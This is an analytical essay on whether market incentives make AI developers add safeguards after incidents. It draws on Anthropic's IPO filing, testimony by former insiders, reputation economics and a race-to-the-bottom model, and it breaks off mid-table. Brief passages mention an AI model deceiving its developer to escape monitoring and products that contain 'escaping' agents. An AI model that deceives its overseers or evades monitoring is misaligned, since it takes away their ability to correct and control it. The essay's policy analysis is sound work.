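# Do commercial incentives make AI companies add safeguards after incidents?

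## What guardrails, incidents and self-regulation are

Companies that build AI systems mostly decide for themselves how far to restrict them, including which requests a chatbot refuses, who may open an account and whether a feature that has caused trouble stays online. People who oppose binding rules for AI often argue that governments can leave these choices to the companies, because customers leave when a product hurts someone and the company then tightens its safeguards to keep the rest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a version of this argument to investors in the 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's belief that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". In the same document, Anthropic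 conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Critics reply that competition pushes companies to weaken their safeguards, or that companies act only when courts, regulators and the press make harm expensive.

The claim bundles four questions together:

1. Do companies change anything after an incident?
2. If they do, is commercial interest the reason?
3. Does the change work, and does it last?
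4. Does it come early enough for the harm at issue?

How quickly a company adds a safeguard, why it does so and whether the safeguard works are separate questions, but people often use evidence on one to settle another, which easily leads to mistakes. A company might patch a chatbot within a day only because a judge ordered it to, and users might find a way round the patch within a week. How much a delay matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot invents a court case, the lawyer can correct the filing and the next lawyer gets a better product, but a repair can't help someone who died in the first failure.

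### Guardrails and what they cost

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that limits what an AI system does or who may use it. The innermost kind is trained into the model itself. The developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent, until it declines them reliably. These refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but some are mistaken. A model trained to avoid the subject of poisons may also turn away a nurse who asks about a safe dose, and a customer who meets enough wrong refusals will try a rival. Looser training reduces wrong refusals but lets more harmful answers through.

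Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what the user types and what the model writes back, and can block either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use them in layers. Fast filters screen each exchange as it happens, slower filters that use more computing re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs find failures that the fast filters missed. All of this uses computing, which is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, The Indian Express, 2026), so a safeguard that raised that bill by one per cent would cost about $90 million over six months. Staff also have to read the alerts that filters produce, and making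 a filter more sensitive catches more incidents but gives staff more false alarms to sort through. Companies can't rely on automated monitoring alone. An analysis by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the failures it examined in generative-AI cloud services.

Some guardrails restrict who can use a product and how. A weak age check only asks for a date of birth, while stricter ones require an identity document or estimate the user's age from behaviour. Stricter checks keep out more children but also lose more adults, who give up or don't want to show a passport. Usage limits cap the number of messages, the length of a session or the tools an account can use. They are meant to reduce use, so a company that adds them accepts that loss.

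A company that can't fix a feature quickly can withdraw it, but it then loses any revenue from the feature and annoys the people who relied on it. The same is true of whole models. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense".

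Two more guardrails operate inside the company, out of customers' sight. The first is monitoring internal use. The company records and reviews what its staff do with its models and what its AI agents do (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line). This takes staff time and slows research. The second is pausing training. Anthropic put off training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Delay is expensive because models become outdated quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models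 less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

The total cost is hard to estimate, and Anthropic's prospectus gave no overall figure for safety spending. The nearest figure comes from Wang and Soni, who report that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026. The warnings to investors also deserve somewhat less weight, because companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such a list is good evidence that a cost exists, but not of how large it is.

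### How developers earn money

AI developers earn money mainly from individual subscriptions, fees from businesses and other organisations, and, at some companies, advertising. Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from its AI tools, while Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to help them through a bad year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, The Indian Express reports. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Individual users matter partly because they try Claude on their own and then ask for it at work.

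Each kind of income favours different guardrails. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however much they use the product, so a usage limit can save the company money unless it leads the subscriber to cancel. Advertising income depends on attention, so a measure that shortens sessions or turns away teenagers reduces it, although advertisers also dislike seeing their brands next to a scandal. Business customers worry that a tool might embarrass them in front of their own clients. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, so safety and sales go together. He was describing his own product, but the reasoning is plausible for harms that would fall on the buyer.

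It works less well when the buyer wants the guardrail removed. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, and when the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep the prompts and responses of everyone using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for 30 days, to check for misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes what followed. Business customers disliked the rule, and Anthropic listed it as a risk to its own success. OpenAI announced a version with no retention in August. Less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on an alternative, which it began to roll out in November. Under the new system, customers store the records on their own servers for 30 days, and Anthropic runs occasional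 automated checks for signs of cyberattacks without access to the underlying data.

Many of those customers had presumably chosen Claude partly because it seemed safe. But they were paying for protection from harm to themselves, and the retention rule mainly protected other people, such as the targets of a cyberattack, who pay Anthropic nothing. Economists call harm to people other than a company and its customers an externality, and neither the company nor its customers have much financial reason to prevent it.

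### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, one of the most prominent public collections, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. But the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own incident monitor, counts only harm that has happened, and so does the European Union's AI Act when it defines a "serious incident". California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most capable models, covers deaths and injuries but also some cases in which nobody has been harmed yet, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Near misses matter for judging whether companies act in time, because they give companies a chance to learn before harm occurs.

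Incidents reach the databases mostly through the news. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable media, and the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, which its editors filter before publishing. Editors sometimes add cases years after they happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, including a failure of Google's earthquake alerts from February 2023. A large cluster came from Kosovo because Atherton had decided to work backwards through the local press there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

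An entry in an incident database records an allegation that somebody published and an editor had time to process. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that these databases lack buy-in from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Problems that a company found and fixed privately will mostly be missing. Their absence hides some of the self-correction that defenders of the market have in mind and overrepresents cases where journalists were already applying pressure, which could bias the evidence in two directions.

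### Three forms of self-regulation

Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, alone or jointly. Its simplest form is a one-off fix, where a company retrains a model or switches off a feature after something goes wrong. The company doesn't have to publish a rule, and it can later reverse the fix without telling anyone.

A published framework is a more formal policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Companies also publish looser lists of promises. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page, for example, includes testing before release and working with outside experts to find weak points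 in its usage policy.

Companies can also make a joint pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Such a pledge carries no legal penalty of its own, but other companies and the host governments can see which companies have not kept it.

Self-regulation has since come to overlap with law. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a framework. A company that updates its framework today may be honoring a voluntary commitment, complying with the law, or both.

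### The problem of proof

The same ambiguity affects nearly every change that follows an incident. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, and three weeks later the company introduces an age check. The company may have feared losing customers. It may also have planned the check months earlier, received a letter from a regulator, or had a lawsuit to settle. Some of its staff may have thought the check was right. Companies also add safeguards often, Anthropic's pause over the security of its weights being one example, so some will follow an incident by coincidence.

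Commercial interest is hard to define because fines and damages cost companies money, just as lost customers do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a single sentence in which Anthropic names safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as threats to its business. A finance department may see these as the same kind of loss, but the difference matters to legislators because customers could still leave if there were no law, while the fines depend on it.

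Timing can separate some of these explanations. A change made two days after a news story and a year before any lawsuit is hard to attribute to the lawsuit. Timing doesn't help when the story, the lawsuit and the regulator's letter all arrive in the same week. It can also mislead, because a change released soon after a story may have been finished before the story appeared.

Internal documents are better evidence. An email that weighs lost subscriptions against the cost of a filter is close to direct evidence of motive, and a dated product plan can show that a change was already planned. Outsiders usually see such documents only through court cases, so the sample leans towards companies in legal trouble. Public statements are weaker evidence because companies write them for an audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much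 it would pay for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right, readers who take the prospectus literally would overestimate the commercial motive.

The third kind of evidence comes from comparing companies that had an incident with those that didn't. If every developer adds an age check in the same month, the cause is more likely to be a new law than one firm's scandal. If only the firm with the scandal adds one, the scandal probably mattered, but we still wouldn't know whether the company feared losing customers or being sued. By these standards, the evidence is unusually clear in the retention dispute at Anthropic, where customers complained, the company itself named the commercial risk, a rival offered looser terms, and the change came soon after. But that dispute was about softening a guardrail, and no incident caused it.

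It is hard to find a good control group for a company that has had an incident, because there are only a few large developers and they watch each other closely. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation affecting all of them. If a company tightened its safeguards after a rival's disaster, a study that used it as a control would understate how much incidents change behaviour.

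## The view that the market makes companies correct themselves

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, stated this view plainly on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said, according to Business Today's *If you’re not confident... don’t release it*. He said that a company that doubts its product's safety should not release it. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he also called the choice between speed and safety a false one, and told companies to move as fast as possible but to pause if they sense that they are losing control. Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia* traces his position to his belief that AI is hardware and software that people built and can therefore control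 like any other product, which makes safety a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers.

Huang is less absolute than that speech suggests. In an interview that Fortune (2026) published in June, he accepted that some government regulation and safety standards are needed. At King Charles's AI meeting, he said that lawmakers should regulate products, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Regulate the products*. When the journalist Ezra Klein pressed him, he answered, "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him listing civil and criminal liability among the things that should restrain a developer. So his position is roughly that existing law plus a company's own judgement is enough, and the "market forces" he has in mind include the fear of being sued. He also has a stake in the matter, because Nvidia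 promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xataka points out that rules that slow releases or make them more expensive would hurt that strategy more than they would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other opponents of new rules distrust the companies that ask for them. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a large incumbent requests safety regulation, officials should ask whether it is "for the benefit of the incumbent". Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quotes him with approval. Harrison, a partner at the venture-capital firm Contrary, thinks the largest AI companies want rules that would keep smaller rivals out. That may well be true of some rules, but it doesn't show that companies will correct themselves without regulation. Harrison also writes that a company's incentives survive public pressure but its values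 don't, which would mean that whether companies correct themselves depends on their incentives.

### Learning from release

OpenAI's contribution to the market view explains how companies learn what to fix more than why they would want to fix it. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system to a limited group, watches how people use and abuse it, fixes what goes wrong, and then widens access or moves on to a stronger model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) justifies this by arguing that laboratory testing cannot predict all the ways people will misuse a product. Because OpenAI runs its best models on its own servers, it can see misuse and act on it. It also used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong to improve GPT-4, which it rated 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

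An earlier OpenAI post contains a better argument for learning this way. It was written about two years after the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. The misuse that appeared often differed from the kinds the company had feared most, so rules written in 2020 around the experts' worst fears would have addressed at least partly the wrong problems.

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, how much developers can learn from deployment depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI now believes that AI improves in steps, so each system is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead jumped suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ability, developers would learn little about strong systems from weak ones and should treat today's systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it at first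 withheld its model GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accused the company of rewriting the history of AI safety with its GPT-2 example, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*.

OpenAI doesn't think iterative deployment justifies releasing every model. It calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and expects that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users. It also didn't conclude that the market was enough. The 2023 post says that regulation is needed to ensure developers adopt rigorous safety evaluations, and that governments and AI providers must ensure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". Iterative deployment could help a company find out what to fix, but the company still needs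 a reason to spend money on fixing it.

### Repeat customers

The classic argument is that a company might correct itself to avoid losing repeat customers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company will keep a promise about quality that no court can enforce. They assumed conditions that strongly favor the market, in which customers know who made the product, tell one another about bad quality at no cost, and never again buy from a company that cheated. They also assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty for its own sake.

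Suppose a company that keeps its quality up earns an extra profit of H every year, over and above what its people and equipment could earn elsewhere. If it sells poor quality at the full price, it earns C for one year and then loses its customers. With a yearly interest rate r, the honest income is worth H/r today and the dishonest income is worth C/(1 + r), so honesty pays when

C/H < (1 + r)/r.

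At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating is worthwhile only if a year of it brings in more than 21 times the honest yearly profit. This is why reputation works so well for many ordinary businesses. But the result depends heavily on how much the company cares about later years. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it soon might discount the future at 50 per cent a year, which would lower the threshold to three times the honest yearly profit.

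The argument also depends on H being more than zero. In a perfectly competitive market the price only covers costs, so an honest company has no extra profit to lose, and Klein and Leffler conclude that it will always cheat. Customers have to pay somewhat more than cost to keep a seller honest. Adam Smith made a similar point about the wages of goldsmiths, whom people trust with precious metals. Spending on a brand also helps, because a company can't recover that money once its name is ruined, whereas it could rent its computers to somebody else. Fierce price competition in AI therefore conflicts with relying on reputation for safety, since companies will have less to lose if their models become nearly identical and sell close to cost.

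The model, in which customers discover bad quality after one purchase, fits some AI failures better than others. A chatbot that gets dates wrong will annoy its users within a day, and its developer will hear about it. But if a product lacks a safeguard against a rare disaster, nearly everyone who uses it will find nothing wrong. If the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the company can expect to save money on the safeguard for about ten years before anyone notices.

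### Business buyers, staff, investors and speed

Business buyers come closest to Klein and Leffler's well-informed customers. They can test a model before they sign, put terms in a contract, and deprive the developer of a lot of revenue if they leave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects this sort of demand to decide which developers win. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he said, according to Business Today. An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. The prediction is most believable for agents, since a company that gives software access to its files and accounts has obvious reasons to want it to act as intended.

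Staff can also leave. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and a resignation for reasons of conscience brings bad publicity. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, people in Silicon Valley discussed the subject for days, according to Herrera (2026) in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*. It is less clear whether departures improve safeguards. The people who leave over safety are the ones who argued for it in meetings, and a company that replaces them with less worried colleagues may approve the next risky release more easily.

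Investors worry about lawsuits. Zuckerberg has argued, in a post that Xataka describes, that every lab has an incentive to train its models safely, partly because it would be legally responsible if something went wrong. Marc Benioff told Herrera that product-liability law could hold AI developers to account much as it does carmakers. Benioff runs Salesforce, buys AI models and invests in some of the companies that make them. Investors would presumably mark down a company facing large claims, although financial evidence is needed to show how much they have done so.

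The argument also rests on speed, since a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user overnight, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and more years to amend it. Huang has warned against "premature regulation" at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business wrote up, and Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that haven't happened. Companies can act faster than legislatures, but a legislator also wants to know how soon they will. The advantage also shrinks for the open-weight models that Nvidia favours, since a developer can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

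### Safety as a business

Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that safety work should itself be run for profit. They argue that companies rarely act for ethical reasons and respond instead to lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and trouble with hiring, so a business that sells them a way to avoid these problems will achieve more than a charity that appeals to their conscience. Their model is cybersecurity, where expensive break-ins created a market for firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They add that non-profits depend on a few donors, any of whom may stop giving, and get little feedback on whether their work is useful, while a business finds out quickly because customers stop paying if it isn't.

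Nvidia already offers something like this, an Open Agent Safety Platform that it says can quarantine an escaping agent within "milliseconds". Its partners on the platform include Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Mother Jones observes that the platform looks like an alternative to regulation when considered alongside Huang's speeches.

I find the argument convincing as far as it goes, but two things limit it.

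Buyers pay for protection against harm to themselves, as Anthropic's dispute with its customers over data retention showed, so a safety firm that sells what buyers will pay for will neglect harm to everyone else. Sellers of protection also gain from fear. Huang himself made this complaint five days before Dreamforce, when he told an investor conference that there was a lot of talk about cyber threats because the industry had products to launch, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Many advocates of for-profit safety don't oppose regulation and expect it to create much of the demand.

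### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a company is weighing a guardrail that would cost $20 million a year in lost use and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident by 60 per cent. An incident would cost the company $200 million.

| | Before any incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly chance without the guardrail | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated yearly chance with the guardrail | 4% | 12% |
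| Expected yearly saving | $12 million | $36 million |
| Yearly cost of the guardrail | $20 million | $20 million |
| Does the company add it? | No | Yes |

The saving is the fall in the chance of an incident multiplied by the incident's cost. At first that is 6 per cent of $200 million, or $12 million, and afterwards it is 18 per cent, or $36 million. The company decides to add the guardrail once it puts the yearly chance of an incident above about 17 per cent. Only its estimate of the danger changes, while the guardrail and the cost of an incident stay the same.

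A company can rationally raise its estimate of the yearly risk from 10 to 30 per cent after an incident. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its product has a hidden flaw, that the flaw would cause an incident in 30 per cent of years, and that without the flaw there would be no incidents. Its overall estimate is then 10 per cent. An incident proves that the flaw exists, which raises the estimate to 30 per cent. A year without an incident lowers it to about 8 per cent, which makes the guardrail look even less worthwhile. A company that only follows its interest may therefore rationally wait for the first incident before adding the guardrail, and become less worried with each year that passes without one.

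Defenders of the market can fairly answer that this is how it should be. Spending $20 million to save $12 million is wasteful, and a company that added every possible guardrail in advance would have an expensive product that refused many of its users' requests. They can add that the company still has a reason to pay for testing, even when it has no reason to pay for the guardrail, because a test that reliably revealed the flaw would be worth up to about $5.3 million to it in the first year.

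The answer holds only if the $200 million covers all the harm. Suppose an incident also does $200 million of damage to people who can't recover it from the company. The guardrail then prevents $24 million of expected harm a year for $20 million, so it is worth having from the start. But it saves the company only $12 million, so the company still waits.

### What customers have to be able to do

The threat of losing customers works only if customers notice the harm, and many can't. Someone whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision may think it gave good advice, and customers don't see an agent misbehave in a developer's internal tests. Benioff, one of the industry's most powerful buyers, told Herrera that "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab", and proposed a public ranking of companies by their ethical standards. On the same Dreamforce stage, Dario Amodei of Anthropic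 called on the industry to recommit to transparency and set standards for everyone (Kelly, 2026, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*). Supporters of the market view reply that customers don't have to look for themselves, because journalists, researchers and specialist testers do it for them. Zuckerberg has suggested that a larger network of independent evaluators could help, though Xataka notes that he didn't go as far as backing Anthropic's call to give them deeper access. Klein and Leffler's model allows for imperfect information, but when news travels badly, or new customers keep arriving who haven't heard it, cheating becomes more profitable and the profit margin needed to prevent it rises.

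For the market to correct a company, customers must also blame the right one. Salesforce built its new Koa model on Nvidia's open Nemotron, and a client that gets a harmful answer from it may not know whether Nvidia's training or Salesforce's changes were at fault. Klein and Leffler warn that where buyers can't tell producers apart, one company's poor quality reduces sales across the industry, so each company has less reason to take care. However, Salesforce knows whose model it used and can complain or switch on its clients' behalf. Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to watch one another. In *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, Stanciuc (2026) recounts how Amodei, who wanted the industry to look at its own record, made a related point with a story about a carmaker whose rival has trouble with its brakes.

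A customer who notices the harm and knows whom to blame must still be able to switch to another product. An employee uses the assistant that the employer chose, and a firm that has built its software around one model would need months to replace it. The market's defenders can fairly reply that developers compete hard and that even Anthropic's two largest customers had no long-term contract. According to ETV Bharat, Huang told the Dreamforce audience that open models had grown from about 30 per cent of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70 per cent. That figure comes from a seller, but if it is even roughly right, many buyers have been able to change suppliers. But their ability to switch pushes a developer to add safeguards only if a safer rival exists, and some buyers will switch to a model that refuses less.

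The weakest premise of this view is that the people harmed are the customers. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image didn't choose the image generator. Xataka mentions the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights around the world in 2024. The stranded passengers hadn't bought anything from CrowdStrike, a company that advocates of for-profit safety cite as a success.

Huang, Zuckerberg and Benioff all reply by pointing to liability. If victims can sue, harm to strangers becomes a cost to the company, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. In the worked example, a court that made the company pay the other $200 million would raise the expected saving to $24 million, and the company would add the guardrail before the first incident. The reply is sound, but it relies on courts as much as on customers, and it fails where a victim can't prove what happened or where the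 damage exceeds what the company could pay. Huang seems to accept that such cases could exist. He told Klein that if developers had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great.

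## The view that competition and revenue weaken safeguards

In the worked example, the company added its guardrail after an incident because the guardrail saved $36 million a year and cost only $20 million in lost use. But if rivals don't add one too, customers who dislike the guardrail can switch to a product without it, and the lost use might rise to $45 million. That would exceed the $36 million saving, so the company would drop the guardrail even after an incident. It would keep the guardrail only if it thought the yearly chance of another incident was above 37.5 per cent, or expected an incident to cost it more than $250 million.

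Critics of self-regulation think AI companies face choices like this all the time. Several of these critics have worked at the companies, including one who runs Anthropic.

### What "market pressure" can mean

People use "market pressure" to mean three different things. A company may lose customers to rivals with weaker safeguards, it may earn money from uses that a safeguard would block, or its products may harm outsiders whom it does not have to compensate.

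Only the loss of customers to laxer rivals requires competition. Suppose two companies, A and B, each face the decision above after an incident. If both add the guardrail, each loses $20 million of use and saves $36 million. If only one adds it, that company loses $45 million of use, and the other picks up the extra $25 million. In millions of dollars a year, compared with neither adding it, the results are:

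| | B adds the guardrail | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A adds the guardrail | A gains 16, B gains 16 | A loses 9, B gains 25 |
| A doesn't | A gains 25, B loses 9 | No change for either |

Each company earns more by holding out, whatever the other does, so neither adds the guardrail and both miss out on $16 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the result depends on how much the holdout gains. If most of the departing users went elsewhere and B gained only $10 million by holding out, B would earn more by adding the guardrail too. Company A could then go first, provided it was confident that B would follow. Much of the disagreement about competition is over which of these two cases is closer to the AI industry.

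Even a company with no rivals can lose revenue by adding safeguards if it earns money directly from unconstrained use. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) includes a report by the research firm Graphika on AI "undressing" images, which had grown from a niche of pornography forums into a "scaled and monetized online business". A company that sells such images can't block them without losing its product. The problem is milder for general-purpose chatbots, since guardrails would block only some of their paid use.

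When some of the harm falls on outsiders, a guardrail costs the company the same, but the company undercounts its benefit. In the earlier example with $200 million of uncompensated damage, the guardrail prevents $72 million of expected harm per year after the first incident, but the company still counts only $36 million. According to testimony submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee, social media companies have paid few of the costs of the harms they facilitated. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, blames this partly on Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. He told senators that overriding state AI laws would risk repeating the mistake. Carson has a stake in this comparison because his group campaigns for AI rules. The comparison doesn't depend on how fiercely the platforms compete.

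The remedies differ too. If all developers agreed to add the same guardrail, none would lose customers to a laxer rival. But they would still lose the money they earned from harmful use, and the agreement wouldn't give them a reason to care about people who aren't their customers. They might all agree on a standard that suits them and leaves those people unprotected.

### What former insiders report

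Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, concluded from their time as directors that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit all of humanity, and when it later needed capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary but left the non-profit board in charge. Toner and McCauley write that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, but that self-governance didn't work there.

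Both women left the board in November 2023, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive days after the board had dismissed him. They know the company from the inside, but they also lost a dispute with Altman. Their argument may also prove less than they claim, because a non-profit board's failure to control a business that needed billions of dollars doesn't show that a more ordinary company would neglect safety, particularly if its customers demanded it.

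In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, given to a Senate subcommittee that September, Toner (2024) goes into more detail. She describes companies that have to move fast, beat competitors to market and raise money, with no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. In some of them, she says, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, when it should be the other way around. Competition could have this effect without anyone choosing to be reckless, because a team that has a deadline but no agreed standard for testing will naturally cut the work that nobody can measure.

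When Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed Toner for examples, she gave two (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In the first, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of the joint board that it and OpenAI had set up to review releases of OpenAI's models. In the second, which came later, OpenAI launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it, and people inside the company raised concerns that it hadn't fully carried out its safety commitments. The second example is better evidence of competitive pressure, because the Google event plausibly explains the launch date. Toner was relying on public reports for both examples, and neither shows how a company behaves after its product has hurt someone.

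She also said that people at multiple companies had told her, roughly, "please help us slow down". They wanted outside rules they could point to when colleagues pushed for speed. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told the same hearing that the company had repeatedly put fast deployment ahead of rigour, and that the whole industry had the same incentive.

Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. Since then he has made binding AI regulation his priority and helped write two California bills, so he came to the Senate as an advocate. His main example is Facebook's decision in 2018 to reduce the number of viral videos on its platforms and show more posts from friends and family, so that people's time there would be "well spent". TikTok took the audience for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram then promoted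 the same kind of video to win it back. Harris concluded that when one company holds back, a less scrupulous rival takes the business it gives up.

The example is suggestive, but TikTok might have grown just as fast if Facebook had kept its viral videos. Harris was also asked whether every company had cut its trust and safety staff, and he said TikTok was the one that had been hiring them, often after other companies had let them go. A company can apparently outcompete others with a more compelling product and still spend more on some kinds of safety.

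He also told senators a story that he said circulates in at least two of the largest technology companies. In it, several people run from a bear, which stands for the regulators, and the bear catches only the slowest. A company that believes this will spend only enough on safety to stay ahead of the worst performer. If all companies reason this way, the worst performer's safety standard determines everyone else's.

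The most persuasive case is in a New York Times article that Harris attached to his testimony. Google already had technology much like ChatGPT when OpenAI released its chatbot on 30 November 2022, but fear of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed Google and other large companies. Within nine days, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products at once. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed the safety of new technology, and his staff created a "green lane" for quicker approvals. One topic on their slides was "What are we missing in order to fast-track approvals?" The executives eventually compromised on a limited release that Google would call an experiment.

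Google's technology was hardly safer on 9 December than it had been in November, so the change is hard to explain except by the rival's release. But Pichai had also learned from that release that the public would love a chatbot even if it made mistakes, which made releasing one less risky. Competition made Google less cautious, though the company did keep some guardrails.

Investors add to the pressure, because companies that need billions of dollars for computing have to persuade them that revenue will grow quickly. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, notes that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion a few weeks after the hearing. Witnesses there had warned that such sums would probably undermine voluntary commitments.

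### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition might reduce safety when the first to finish takes everything. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses only its safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

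A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect whether a disaster occurs.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

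If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

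s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises and as their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because when teams differ widely in skill, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes only 30 per cent of full precautions. If it took 50 per cent, the runner-up could win by taking just under 20 per cent, and would prefer a small chance of succeeding itself to a larger chance that its rival succeeds.

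When μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much ground as separates the strongest possible team from the weakest. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
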